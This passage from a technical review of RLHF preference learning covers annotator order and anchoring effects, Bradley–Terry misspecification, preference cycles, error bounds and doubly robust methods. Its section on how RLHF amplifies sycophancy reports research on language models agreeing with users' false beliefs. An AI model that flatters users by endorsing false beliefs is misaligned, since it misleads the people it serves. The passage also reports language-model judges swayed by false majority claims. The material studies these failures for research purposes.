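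There is little evidence that earlier items shift later preference labels. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) raises the possibility. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists reference points among the likely sources of error and reports that identical content in PRISM received ratings across the whole scale. Anchoring could explain this spread, but so could differences in how people use the scale.

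An experiment in *Human–AI collaboration* comes closer, although its participants chose between two AI agents rather than two texts. Participants tended to pick the first agent they had met if they filled in a questionnaire before choosing, and the second if they chose before the questionnaire. An intervening task was thus enough to change the sign of h.

Studies of perception suggest one way earlier items could affect comparisons. In *Prior and Present Evidence*, people compared the speeds of two vibrations, and their errors were consistent with the memory of the first drifting towards the average of all the vibrations in the experiment. If the same happened with text, an above-average first response would seem worse once the annotator had read the second. That would favour the second position for good responses, the opposite of what *Fragile preferences* found in language models. It is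 an open question whether memory for long answers behaves like memory for vibrations.

Koo and colleagues tested the effect of displayed opinions more directly by adding a false statement to some comparisons, such as that 85% of people believed one of the two systems was better. Crowd workers' choices followed the statement 47% of the time, against a random benchmark of 25%. That benchmark is appropriate if a choice counts only when it is the same in both orders, but in a single comparison random choices would match the statement half the time. A safer baseline comes from another condition in the same study, which added an irrelevant remark, such as that one system likes oranges and apples. Workers favoured the system in the remark 35% of the time, so the false majority seems to have added about 12 percentage points.

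Many of the language models were far more susceptible. ChatGPT followed the false majority 86% of the time and Vicuna, an early open model, 81%. GPT-4 did so 0% of the time, which is lower than we would expect from a judge that ignored the statement, since such a judge should sometimes prefer the same response anyway.

Irrelevant material can also change labels without pushing them in any one direction. Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What the Image Shows*, asked thirteen vision-language models whether a phrase in a sentence was literal or figurative. Adding an image changed about 20% of the labels, even though the prompts told the models to ignore it. When two images led to different labels, only 37% of the changes went towards the meaning shown. This was a classification task, but a similar effect on preferences would act more like noise than anchoring.

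### What randomization and extra terms can remove

The remedies for order effects work well. Randomization prevents the bonus from favouring any kind of response, and an h term in the model removes the remaining distortion if the bonus is constant. Averaging the log-odds from the two orders, instead of the probabilities, has the same effect. In the example above, 1.5 and 0.5 average to exactly 1. Cai and colleagues simulated a bonus that varied between pairs. A model with one h per judge still ranked items better than a model without h, though its rank correlation with the truth fell from about 0.97 to 0.93.

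Cai and colleagues show that h can be estimated if some pair appears in both orders, or if the position differences around some loop of comparisons do not cancel. Ordinary RLHF data meet neither condition, because each pair appears once and the pairs form no loops. If the reward for each response could be set independently, any position bonus could be explained as a difference in quality. Developers can separate the two only because the order is random and the reward class links the rewards of similar responses.

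Neither remedy works for a preference for length, because length is a property of the response and not of the context. Xu, Zeng and colleagues show that adding δ to the reward of every wordy answer and subtracting δ from the model's term for wordiness leaves every predicted probability unchanged. In 48 sets of real judgements, the data contained no information about how to separate the reward from the wordiness term, and collecting 26 times as many comparisons did not help. They could estimate the term only by showing the same content in a terse and a wordy version and assuming that both had the same true quality.

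The simplest protection against decoys is to show two responses at a time. If annotators must see more, developers can add terms for the other options on the screen. *DeepHalo* (2026) models an option's utility as a base value plus contributions from each other option and from combinations of them. A dominated decoy raises the option's utility, and a similar option lowers it. The base value could serve as the reward, but only if the same responses are shown with different alternatives. Otherwise the base value can absorb the contributions, just as rewards can absorb h.

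With AI judges, developers can also score every option separately. Rajput and colleagues asked one yes-or-no question per category and found that this nearly eliminated the influence of other categories but lowered accuracy by 8.7 percentage points. Comparing options directly evidently helps the model choose, so removing context effects can also remove useful information.

Randomization offers less protection against anchoring. Shuffling the items keeps earlier ones from systematically favouring one kind of response, but it cannot remove the influence of anything constant, such as the wording of the question. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) concludes that human feedback reflects the interface as well as people's preferences. Shuffling also leaves the labels from one session dependent on each other, so they can contain less information than the same number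 of independent labels. The standard guarantees assume the labels are independent.

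## What a Bradley–Terry fit recovers when the model is wrong

Maximum likelihood returns a reward even when no reward reproduces the preference probabilities. That reward depends on both what annotators prefer and which pairs they compared.

### The closest Bradley–Terry model

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the data and assume nothing about how people choose. Fix a prompt and let D(a,b) be the share of comparisons in which a wins and b loses. The data then determine two numbers for each pair:

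m(a,b) = D(a,b) + D(b,a), the share of comparisons that involve this pair,

P(a,b) = D(a,b)/m(a,b), the rate at which annotators prefer a.

A reward r predicts the rate Q(a,b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)). With unlimited data, the Bradley–Terry loss is the sum over all pairs of

m(a,b) · [−P log Q − (1 − P) log(1 − Q)].

The bracket has two parts. One is the randomness of the labels themselves, which no choice of reward can change. The other is the KL divergence between the true and predicted label,

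KL(P ‖ Q) = P log(P/Q) + (1 − P) log((1 − P)/(1 − Q)).

Maximum likelihood therefore finds the Bradley–Terry probabilities closest to the true ones in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by m(a,b), the frequency with which annotators compare it. If some reward in the class matches the true probabilities, the fit recovers them for every compared pair. Otherwise, the fit accepts larger errors on some pairs to reduce errors on others, and errors on frequently compared pairs count more. DPO makes the same tradeoff among the rewards that its policies can express.

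### Independent winners and losers

Pukdee and colleagues also restate representability as a condition on the data: for every compared pair, D(a,b)/D(b,a) must equal w(a)/w(b) for some positive strengths w. One way to satisfy this is to draw the winner from one distribution, p₊, and the loser independently from another, p₋. Then D(a,b) is p₊(a) · p₋(b), the condition holds with w = p₊/p₋, and the reward is

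r(a) = log(p₊(a)/p₋(a)).

Independence between the winner and the loser is sufficient for Bradley–Terry to hold, but not necessary. When annotators who follow Bradley–Terry choose between two responses from one policy, the winner and the loser are generally dependent. Pukdee and colleagues prove only that some other data set with independent winners and losers would have the same preference probabilities. They warn that Bradley–Terry may be misspecified when developers create the winner by editing the loser, because the two are then strongly dependent. But strong dependence does not prove misspecification. If each winner is an edit of its own loser, the comparisons form no loops, so the labels alone cannot contradict the model.

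Developers can make the winning and losing responses independent by generating the winners with a "good" model and the losers with a "bad" one. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) describes such data, in which a 7-billion-parameter model generated every winning response and a 3-billion-parameter model generated every losing one. The two models generate their responses independently given the prompt, so the labels fit Bradley–Terry exactly without any annotator.

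The reward recovered from such data measures how much more likely the good generator is than the bad one to write a given response. Suppose the good generator uses a bulleted list 60% of the time and the bad one 30%, and they differ in no other way. When exactly one response in a pair has a list, that response wins 78% of the time, and the fitted reward gives lists a bonus of 1.25 regardless of whether people prefer them. If the generators never write the same kind of response, as when one gives only correct answers and the other only wrong ones, the ratio of their probabilities is infinite for the good generator's responses, and the best fit pushes the rewards apart without limit.

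A perfect fit to these labels is therefore no evidence that the reward tracks quality. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) checked labels based on model size against known answers. Where exactly one of the two responses was correct, the label favoured the correct one in 84.5% to 89.1% of pairs for search tasks, but only in 66.3% to 66.8% for reasoning. More than three quarters of all pairs could not be checked this way, mostly because both responses were wrong.

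Training on such data can still work. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that a model can improve by learning from the difference between two weak responses, even if both are worse than its own. In *Decomposing the Delta*, pairs from the two small models improved reasoning roughly as much as pairs of correct and incorrect responses from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. But *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* reports that size-based pairs from one family of search models failed to improve a stronger model.

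Filtering can make the fit inexact. If developers discard pairs in which an AI judge prefers the bad generator's response, the odds in the remaining data are the original odds multiplied by the judge's odds, so any cycles in the judge's preferences reappear in the labels.

### One cycle under different sampling schemes

Suppose annotators prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, each with probability 0.7. No reward reproduces these three rates, and the preferences don't single out a best response.

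To find the fit, set the derivative of the loss with respect to each reward to zero. For response a this gives

Σ m(a,y) · [Q(a,y) − P(a,y)] = 0,

where the sum runs over the other responses y. Each response must win as many comparisons under the model as it does in the data. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, each response wins exactly half its comparisons. Equal rewards satisfy the condition, so every prediction is 0.5.

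If annotators compare only a with b and b with c, the model can match both rates exactly. Additive log-odds then imply that annotators prefer a to c 84.5% of the time, but the true rate is 30%.

Intermediate schemes give intermediate answers:

| Share of comparisons on (a,b), (b,c), (a,c) | a over b | b over c | a over c | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *True preferences* | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 | none |
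| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | three-way tie |
| 40%, 40%, 20% | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.60 | a |
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.71 | a |
| 50%, 50%, none | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.845 | a |
| none, 50%, 50% | 0.155 | 0.70 | 0.30 | b |
| 50%, none, 50% | 0.70 | 0.155 | 0.30 | c |

Any of the three responses can rank first, depending on which pair is left out of the data. A modest imbalance also breaks the tie. If annotators compare a with c half as often as the other pairs, a ranks first and the model predicts that annotators prefer a to c, although they prefer c 70% of the time. A policy that maximizes the fitted reward then always gives a.

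The training loss does not reveal how badly the fit predicts a rarely compared pair. The average KL divergence per comparison is 0.082 with equal sampling, 0.052 when only 10% of comparisons are between a and c, and zero when there are none. The average falls even though the prediction for a and c gets worse. Testing on held-out comparisons has the same problem if developers sample them in the same way.

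### Responses sampled from a policy

Developers usually sample both responses from a policy, so the policy's probabilities determine how often each pair occurs. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) proved in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to such pairs reproduces each response's average win rate against the policy's responses. Since a higher reward means a higher predicted win rate against every opponent, the rewards rank responses by this average, which is a Borda score.

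In the cycle, suppose the policy gives a and b 20% of the time each and c 60% of the time. If a comparison between identical responses counts as half a win, the average win rates are 42% for a, 58% for b and 50% for c. Response b ranks first because it beats the policy's most common response. The model predicts that annotators prefer b to a about 66% of the time, but the true rate is 30%. If training then makes b the most common response and developers collect new comparisons, a will rank first, and c will rank first after another round.

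Munos and colleagues proved that this dependence is general. If the fitted model gets any pair wrong, there is some other policy that gives the same responses with different probabilities, and fitting to data sampled from it produces different reward gaps. This happens because the fit balances its errors. If it overstates how often b beats a, it must understate how often b beats some other response, and sampling a more often upsets that balance.

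A general preference model can match each rate separately, so it avoids this problem, but only for pairs that occur in the data. Without any comparisons between a and c, it could not learn from the data that the true rate is 0.3.

Adding a near copy of a response has the same effect as giving that response extra probability. An earlier example showed that a near copy can distort choices among three responses shown together, but when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, copies also matter when annotators see only two at a time. If we add a near copy of c to the cycle and compare all pairs equally often, b beats both c and the copy, loses only to a, and ranks first. The model then predicts that annotators prefer b to a 60% of the time, although they actually favor a.

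Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that adding near copies of responses can change the fitted rewards substantially, even when the data contain the exact preference rate for every pair. They also tested this on descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o mini, which also simulated three types of annotator who valued food, art and romance differently. Descriptions focused on romance received the highest average reward in the original data, but those focused on art did after near copies were added. Each description appeared in only one comparison, as in ordinary RLHF data. The sampling scheme can therefore matter even when no pair recurs, because a neural network gives similar texts similar rewards, so the rewards it learns depend on how often each kind of response is compared with each other kind. They designed the data to show the effect and did not estimate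 how common it is in practice.

Their remedy weights each response by the share of all possible responses that lie closer to it than to any other response in the data. Two near copies split the weight that one would get alone, so adding a copy barely changes the fitted rewards. The weighting is then deliberate rather than accidental, but it still depends on how developers measure the distance between texts and what they count as a possible response.

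Another option is to ignore how often each pair is compared. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) describes a method that estimates the log-odds for every pair, then fits score differences to them by least squares, weighting all pairs equally. For the cycle, this gives three equal scores even if annotators rarely compare a with c. But the method requires an estimate for every pair, and a near copy of c would still move b to the top because the copy adds new pairs.

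### When preferences tilt one way and rewards the other

The choice of pairs can also determine whether training encourages a fault such as sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with a user's false belief. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) measure annotators' bias as the average log-odds of preferring an agreeing response to a correcting one, with responses drawn from the policy before training. If a Bradley–Terry model can represent the preferences, this average equals the mean fitted reward of agreeing responses minus that of correcting ones, so the bias and the reward gap have the same sign.

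Their counterexample shows that the signs can differ when no reward fits. The policy gives two agreeing responses, A₁ and A₂, 10% and 50% of the time, and two correcting responses, C₁ and C₂, 30% and 10% of the time. The table gives the probability that annotators prefer the agreeing response, followed by the fitted model's prediction:

| | Against C₁ | Against C₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A₁ | 0.414 (fitted 0.40) | 0.126 (fitted 0.50) |
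| A₂ | 0.356 (fitted 0.47) | 0.980 (fitted 0.58) |

The average log-odds favour agreeing by 0.316, but the average fitted reward is 0.066 lower for agreeing responses. The average log-odds are positive only because A₂ almost always beats C₂, with log-odds of 3.9. The fit cannot reproduce that result because annotators also prefer C₂ to C₁ 94% of the time and C₁ to A₂ 64% of the time, so the preferences form a cycle.

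The example is less paradoxical given that agreeing responses win only about 48% of the mixed comparisons. By win rate, the annotators slightly favour correction, as the fitted rewards do. Win rate and average log-odds can disagree even when Bradley–Terry holds and the rewards follow the log-odds. If 90% of agreeing responses beat every correction 60% of the time and the other 10% beat every correction only 1% of the time, agreeing responses win 54% of comparisons but have a lower average reward than corrections. When the model is misspecified, the fitted rewards no longer have to follow the average log-odds.

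The fitted rewards do not have to follow any other fixed summary of the annotators' preferences either. If annotators compare all six pairs equally often, and the rewards are averaged under the same policy as before, the same preferences give agreeing responses an average reward about 0.30 higher. Shapira and colleagues proved that when training changes the policy only slightly, agreement becomes more common if agreeing responses have the higher average reward. Light training would therefore make the policy more sycophantic under this sampling scheme and less sycophantic under the earlier one, even though the annotators' preferences are the same.

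The tilt guarantees the sign of the gap if it is large enough relative to the model's error. If all true and fitted probabilities for the mixed pairs lie between δ and 1 − δ, the gap is at least the tilt (the average log-odds) minus ε/(δ(1 − δ)), where ε is the model's average error on those pairs. With probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, a tilt of 0.316 guarantees a positive gap as long as ε is below about 2.8 percentage points. In the counterexample, ε is about 17 points and the probabilities are more extreme, so the guarantee does not apply.

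Shapira and colleagues also scored answers with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts that contained a false belief, answers that agreed with it scored higher on average than answers that corrected it. The counterexample shows that part of a score gap, in either direction, can come from the sampling scheme, so these scores are not direct evidence of what annotators preferred.

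### Why more data does not help

Collecting more comparisons of the same kind brings the fitted reward closer to its limit, but the limit stays the same. Pukdee and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated preferences among 16 items. They started from preferences that fit Bradley–Terry exactly and then added cycles, without changing how often each pair occurred. Each cycle gave every item in it as many extra wins as extra losses, so the best-fitting reward did not change. They trained a small neural network on samples from both versions:

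| Comparisons | Error in predicted probabilities, Bradley–Terry data | Error in predicted probabilities, data with cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 6.9 points | 10.2 points |
| 8,192 | 4.3 points | 8.1 points |
| 131,072 | 2.8 points | 6.6 points |

With the most data, the learned reward was about equally close to the best-fitting one in both versions, but the predictions were much worse for the data with cycles. The reward error and the prediction error were both still falling, but with cycles only the reward error can fall to zero. The experiment also shows that two populations with different preferences can lead to the same reward. Under equal sampling, the same is true of annotators with the cycle of 0.7s and annotators with no preferences.

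Better coverage does not remove the problem either. Pukdee and colleagues measure coverage by how much any two reward functions in the class must differ on the training pairs if they differ on the test pairs. They trained linear reward models on four public data sets and tested them on one of the four, UltraFeedback. Accuracy was 82% after training on UltraFeedback, 78% after training on SHP, which had the best coverage of the other three, and 74 to 75% after training on two safety-focused sets with poor coverage. But the test labels came from another scalar reward model, so they could not contain cycles. In the example with three responses, comparing a with b and b with c would be enough to determine all three rewards if Bradley–Terry held. Because it does not hold, a fit to those comparisons gives a precise but wrong prediction for a against c.

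When the Bradley–Terry model is misspecified, the learned reward depends on how responses are sampled as well as on the annotators. Two developers who hire the same annotators but sample responses from different policies can end up with rewards that rank the same responses differently, and collecting more comparisons on the same pairs will not remove the disagreement.

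## Error bounds that allow for a wrong preference model

The standard proof assumes that preferences follow Bradley–Terry exactly, but a small change extends it to preferences that follow the model only approximately. The bound then has a second term that does not depend on the number of comparisons collected.

### A bound with two terms

As in Zhu and colleagues' theorem, rewards are linear, reward differences are bounded and labels are independent, but annotators may now prefer a to b with any probability p. For benchmark weights θ° chosen from the class, e is the root-mean-square difference between p and σ(θ° · z) over the compared pairs. The misfit is the smallest value of e that any weights in the class can achieve.

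Each comparison enters the gradient at θ° through

(c − σ(θ° · z)) z = (c − p) z + (p − σ(θ° · z)) z.

The term (c − p) z is label noise, and its average shrinks in proportion to √(d/n). The rest comes from the misfit, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits its effect to e. The loss function still has a curvature of at least γ, the smallest slope of the logistic function, so

distance(θ̂, θ°) ≤ (1/γ) · (C · √((d + log(1/δ))/n) + e).

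The learner's confidence set needs this larger radius to contain θ°, so the learner must know an upper limit on e. The argument for the pessimistic policy then works as before and gives

loss ≤ (2/γ) · (C · √((d + log(1/δ))/n) + e) · √(uᵀ Σ⁻¹ u).

The loss here is the shortfall in the benchmark reward θ° · φ. The inverse slope and the coverage factor multiply both the misfit term and the noise term, so poor coverage magnifies both.

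For a numerical example, take 100 features, reward differences of at most 2 (1/γ ≈ 9.5), a coverage factor of 1 and a misfit of two percentage points. The variance of a yes-or-no label is at most 1/4, so the noise typically contributes at most ½√(d/n), which we can use in place of the unknown constant:

| Comparisons | Noise term | Misfit term | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.01 | 0.38 | 3.39 |
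| 10,000 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 1.33 |
| 62,500 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.41 |

The two terms are equal at n = d/(4e²), or 62,500 comparisons. Using sixteen times that many comparisons lowers the bound by only a little more than a third, and no amount of data brings it below 0.38. The slope and coverage do not affect the crossover, because they multiply both terms. Doubling the misfit to four points lowers the crossover to about 15,600 comparisons.

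The loss can never exceed 2 in this example, so the bound for 1,000 comparisons is useless. For the cycle in which each response beats the next 70% of the time, the misfit of 0.2 makes the misfit term 3.8, so the bound is useless at any sample size. A misfit of only 0.02 has the same effect if the coverage factor is 10.

The error in the inferred reward difference can be nearly as large as the bound obtained by dividing the misfit by the slope γ. For the annotators who answer at random one time in ten, the misfit is 0.038, the bound is 0.36, and the actual error is 0.32.

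### A constant term without the coverage factor

*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) gives a bound for a milder failure, in which Bradley–Terry holds but the true reward is not linear. It assumes that some linear reward is within ε of the true reward for every response. The bound for RLHF then adds 2ε to the usual terms, and no coverage factor or inverse slope multiplies the 2ε.

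That constant is too small when coverage is poor. It accounts for the error from judging policies by the linear reward instead of the true one, but it leaves out the bias in the fit, which arises because the labels depend on the true reward. Suppose responses a, b and c have a single feature φ with values 0.1, 0 and 1, and true rewards 1, 0.9 and 0. The line 1 − φ is never off by more than ε = 0.1. If annotators compare only a with b, they choose a slightly more often, and the fitted line has slope +1. A policy that maximizes the fitted reward then always gives c and loses 1, which is ten times ε. The feature differs by only 0.1 between a and b but by 0.9 between a and c, and the fit extrapolates its error over that distance.

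The same thing happens in ordinary regression. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls it misspecification amplification and treats it as unavoidable unless some function in the class is accurate on both the training and test distributions.

For DPO, Nika and colleagues give an alternative extra term, proportional to β times the KL divergence between the best policy in the class and the best policy overall. If the divergence stays bounded, lowering β as the data grow makes this term vanish. That condition is demanding because, as β falls, the best policy overall concentrates on the highest-reward responses, and the log-probabilities of other responses fall in proportion to 1/β. Unless the policy class contains policies that concentrate in the same way, the divergence also grows in proportion to 1/β and the extra term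 does not vanish.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that when DPO's policies cannot express the true reward, training can reverse the order of preferences and lower the policy's reward. The results depend heavily on which pairs are in the data. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) compares RLHF and DPO with unlimited data and perfect optimization, so any remaining performance gap comes from model classes that are too small.

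### What the loss is measured against

The two-term bound holds for any benchmark θ° in the class, though e depends on the benchmark. The misfit term disappears when θ° is the reward that maximum likelihood approaches with unlimited data, which is the KL projection of the true preferences onto the model. At this *projected reward*, the misfits on different pairs cancel in the gradient, so the fitted reward converges to it at the usual rate whatever the annotators prefer.

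That guarantee holds even for the cycle of 0.7s, but it is of little use there because the response ranked first under the projected reward depends on the choice of pairs. A learner can have no loss by this benchmark and still produce a policy that people would reject.

When annotators sometimes answer at random, the natural benchmark is the true reward, and the misfit term measures a real error. When preferences are not representable, no true reward exists in the Bradley–Terry sense, so theorists have to choose another benchmark.

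*Average utility* is the mean of the annotators' utilities, assuming each annotator has a utility function. It exists even when the pooled preferences contain a cycle, but comparisons may not be enough to determine it. If annotators always pick the response they like better, multiplying one group's utilities by ten can change the best policy without changing any label. Guarantees for this benchmark usually bound the distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method achieves.

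*Win rate* requires only the preference probabilities, but it depends on the opponent. In the cycle above, if the reference is the earlier policy that gives a and b 20% of the time each and c 60%, the best policy is to always give b, with a win rate of 58%. But that policy wins only 30% of comparisons with one that always gives a. A Nash equilibrium instead maximizes the win rate against the worst opponent.

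Win rate suits a developer who wants to know whether a new model improves on the old one. Average utility is closer to what most people mean by benefit, but it requires assumptions about how to compare one person's gains with another's. A bound on one does not in general imply a bound on the other.

### Consistency bounds with a gap term

Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, use yet another benchmark, the *ranking error*, which is how often a score function orders a pair differently from its label. Training minimizes the logistic loss instead, and their theorems concern how well a low logistic loss guarantees a low ranking error. If every score function in the class separates every pair of responses by at least a margin m, then

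excess ranking error + G₀ ≤ (1/(βm)) · (excess logistic loss + G).

"Excess" means the amount above the lowest value that any function in the class achieves. G is the *minimizability gap* of the logistic loss, which is the lowest average loss of any single function in the class minus the average loss we would get by choosing the best function separately for each pair. G₀ is the same gap for the ranking error.

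If Bradley–Terry holds and the true reward is realizable, one function is best for every pair, so G is zero. If we ignore the margin requirement, the best single function for the cycle of 0.7 preferences gives all three responses equal scores and has a loss of 0.693. Fitting each pair separately would lower the loss to 0.611. The gap of 0.082 is the average KL divergence left after the best fit.

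However, G can be zero even when the model is wrong. Suppose the data contain a single pair, annotators always prefer the same response, and every function in the class gives the two responses nearly equal scores. With only one pair, fitting it cannot worsen the fit on another, so G is zero even though the predicted probability is off by almost 0.5. Mohri and Zhong use such a pair to prove that, without a margin, no bound of this form can rule out a ranking error of 100%.

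Neural networks cannot satisfy the margin condition if the preferred response changes as the prompt varies continuously, because the score difference must then pass through zero. Mohri and Zhong therefore move the margin into the loss by subtracting m from the score difference. This adds a margin approximation gap to the bound, which can be positive even when Bradley–Terry is right. If annotators prefer one response 70% of the time and m and β are both 1, the gap is about 0.54, so the theorem allows a ranking error about 54 percentage points above the best possible. It therefore guarantees very little when labels are noisy.

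Their training method, SA-DPO, requires a larger margin for responses that differ more in meaning. On UltraFeedback, it correctly ranked 79.0% of clearly different pairs and 70.0% of the most ambiguous pairs, compared with 76.6% and 59.0% for DPO. These gains support the adaptive margin but are not evidence about Bradley–Terry misspecification, since both methods use a single score.

### Using a second model to reduce variance

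Variance-reduced preference optimization (VRPO) keeps the Bradley–Terry reward but trains a more flexible preference model first. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, use this second model to modify the loss:

loss on the human labels − loss the second model expects on the same pairs + loss it expects on fresh pairs from the reference policy.

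If the reference policy produced the data, the last two terms cancel on average. The fitted reward then approaches the same limit as before, even if the second model is poor. VRPO can therefore reduce the noise term, but it does not move the projected reward closer to what people want.

The benefit of VRPO comes from the misfit part of the gradient, (p − σ(θ° · z)) z. At the projected reward, this part averages to zero over all possible pairs, but a finite data set contains too many of some pairs and too few of others. A good second model can estimate this imbalance and correct for it. If Bradley–Terry holds and the reward is realizable, there is no misfit to correct, and Ye and colleagues prove that VRPO has no advantage in large samples. They also prove that under misspecification VRPO lowers the variance of the fitted weights and the loss of the policy, provided the reference policy is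 known and the second model is accurate.

The method is also provably *doubly robust*, meaning that it finds the right reward if either the reference policy or the second model is correct. This result also requires the Bradley–Terry model and its reward class to be correct, so it does not help when either of those is misspecified.

Ye and colleagues tested VRPO on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, which contain human comparisons of an AI assistant's replies. A GPT judge preferred VRPO's responses to DPO's 78–81% of the time, and to those of Dr. DPO, a DPO variant designed for noisy labels, 53–64% of the time. The gains were smaller on summaries of Reddit posts. Ye and colleagues attribute this to using a reference policy other than the one that wrote the summaries in the data.

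Variance reduction alone probably does not explain an 80% win rate. Label noise has variance p(1 − p), and the misfit adds (p − σ)². In the cycle with preference probabilities of 0.7, these terms are 0.21 and 0.04, so even a perfect second model could remove only 16% of the variance. With a misfit of two percentage points, it could remove about 0.2%. The misfit in DPO may be much larger, or the fresh pairs may act as extra training data labelled by a better model.

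### Doubly robust estimates of the win rate

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, change the benchmark to the win rate against the reference policy. Their method, DRPO, estimates this win rate for a candidate policy π as

win rate predicted by a preference model + reweighted average of the model's errors on the human labels.

The weights are π(y|x)/π₀(y|x), so errors count more for responses that the candidate gives more often than the reference policy does.

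The policy that always gives b has a true win rate of 58% against the reference. If the preference model predicts 50% for every pair, its reweighted errors against the human labels add 8 points on average, which brings the estimate to the correct 58%. If the learner also wrongly assumes that the reference policy gives each response a third of the time, the weights on b are too small, and the correction averages only 4.8 points. With a perfect preference model, the correction would average zero whatever the weights, so the estimate would still be right.

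The remaining error is therefore at most proportional to the product of the two models' errors. Xu, Ye and colleagues prove that the learned policy's win rate falls short of the best in its class by at most a constant times

β + √(v/n) + v/n + (error in the reference policy) × (error in the preference model),

where v measures the complexity of the policy class. Like the misfit term, the product does not shrink if both models stay wrong. But a developer who generated the responses knows the reference policy, and then the product is zero even if the preference model is a badly misspecified Bradley–Terry fit. This is possible because the win rate, unlike a true reward, exists for any preferences.

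The guarantee requires the weights to be bounded for every candidate policy, so it weakens as candidates move away from the reference. In practice, the method clips large weights, which reintroduces some bias. The guarantee also does not cover performance against other opponents.

The experiments support the theory best where the truth is known. With artificial preferences between film reviews, the estimate improved with more data when at least one of the two models was right, but hardly improved beyond 800 comparisons when both were wrong. On the Reddit summaries, DRPO with a Bradley–Terry model beat seven DPO variants in 57.5% to 98.5% of comparisons. On the Helpful and Harmless data, that version beat ordinary two-stage RLHF 57% of the time and performed about as well as DPO, while a version with a general preference model did best. On AlpacaEval, however, DRPO did worse than Dr. DPO.

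### Estimating preferences from transitivity alone

Assuming less about preferences can also remove the misfit. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, assume only strong stochastic transitivity, without a reward or a curve that turns rewards into probabilities. For N items and one comparison of every pair, they prove that the best estimator's mean squared error in the preference probabilities is at most a constant times log²(N)/N. The rate under Bradley–Terry is 1/N, so the weaker assumption worsens the rate by only a logarithmic factor. That factor is not negligible in practice, since log²(N) is about 21 for 100 items.

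A Bradley–Terry fit can do much worse on such preferences. Shah and colleagues prove that some strongly transitive preferences are at least a fixed distance from every model that gives each item one score, whatever curve converts score differences into probabilities. In their example, buyers choose the more economical of two cars if the difference in fuel economy is large and otherwise judge by comfort. They prefer car 1 to car 2 with probability 6/8, 3 to 4 with probability 5/8, 1 to 3 with probability 7/8, and 2 to 4 always. If each car had one score, the first two probabilities would mean that the score gap between 1 and 2 exceeds the gap between 3 and 4. The gap between 1 and 3 would then exceed the gap between 2 and 4, which contradicts the last two probabilities.

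The best estimator is hard to compute because it searches over all orderings of the items. Shah and colleagues suspect that no fast algorithm can compute it. A simple alternative, which keeps only the large singular values of the matrix of results, has an error of about 1/√N for N items. With 10,000 items, that rate is 0.01, compared with 0.0001 under Bradley–Terry. Shah and colleagues also prove that, under weaker forms of transitivity, no estimator does much better in the worst case than one built without any assumptions.

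If annotators compare only a share s of the pairs among N items, the error bound becomes proportional to log²(N)/(sN), where sN is roughly the number of comparisons per item. This number is large for a leaderboard of language models but about one in ordinary RLHF data, where collecting more prompts and responses therefore does not reduce the bound. A reward model avoids this problem by using features to share information between responses, but the choice of features brings back the risk of misspecification.

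Strong stochastic transitivity also rules out cycles. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) replaces it with the assumption that the matrix of preference probabilities has approximately low rank, meaning a few hidden factors explain most of the matrix. This structure can represent cycles, and the paper proves error bounds for it.

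## Theorems on preference cycles and reward models

A reward function can rank responses the way majorities do if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. Liu and colleagues prove this in a paper accepted by the *Annals of Statistics*, and they also prove that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. They conclude that reward-based RLHF cannot fully capture human preferences.

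### One cycle among many responses

We can prove the equivalence in two steps. A cycle would require r(a) > r(b) > r(c) > r(a), which is impossible. Conversely, if there are no cycles or ties, some response must beat all the others. Otherwise we could start at any response and keep moving to one that beats it until we returned to an earlier one, which would complete a cycle. We can therefore give the unbeaten response the highest reward, remove it, and repeat with the rest.

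To calculate how likely a cycle is, Liu and colleagues assume that each annotator has a strict ranking of the n responses, drawn from the Luce model. This model generates rankings exactly as Plackett–Luce does. All annotators share the same strengths, which lie within a fixed range. With at least three annotators, the probability of at least one majority cycle is then at least

1 − c₁ · e^(−c₂n),

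where the constants depend on the number of annotators and the range of strengths.

The smallest case has three annotators and three equally strong responses. Each annotator has one of six rankings, so there are 216 equally likely combinations. The majority preferences form a cycle only if one annotator ranks the responses a, b, c, another b, c, a, and the third c, a, b, or if all three rankings are reversed. That happens in 12 combinations, or 1 in 18.

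If there are more responses, we can divide them into non-overlapping triples. Annotators' preferences within one triple are independent of their preferences within another, so the chance that none of k triples cycles is (17/18)^k. The probability of a cycle is therefore at least 43% for 30 responses and 95% for 159. The true probabilities are higher, because 30 responses form 4,060 triples and this calculation uses only ten of them.

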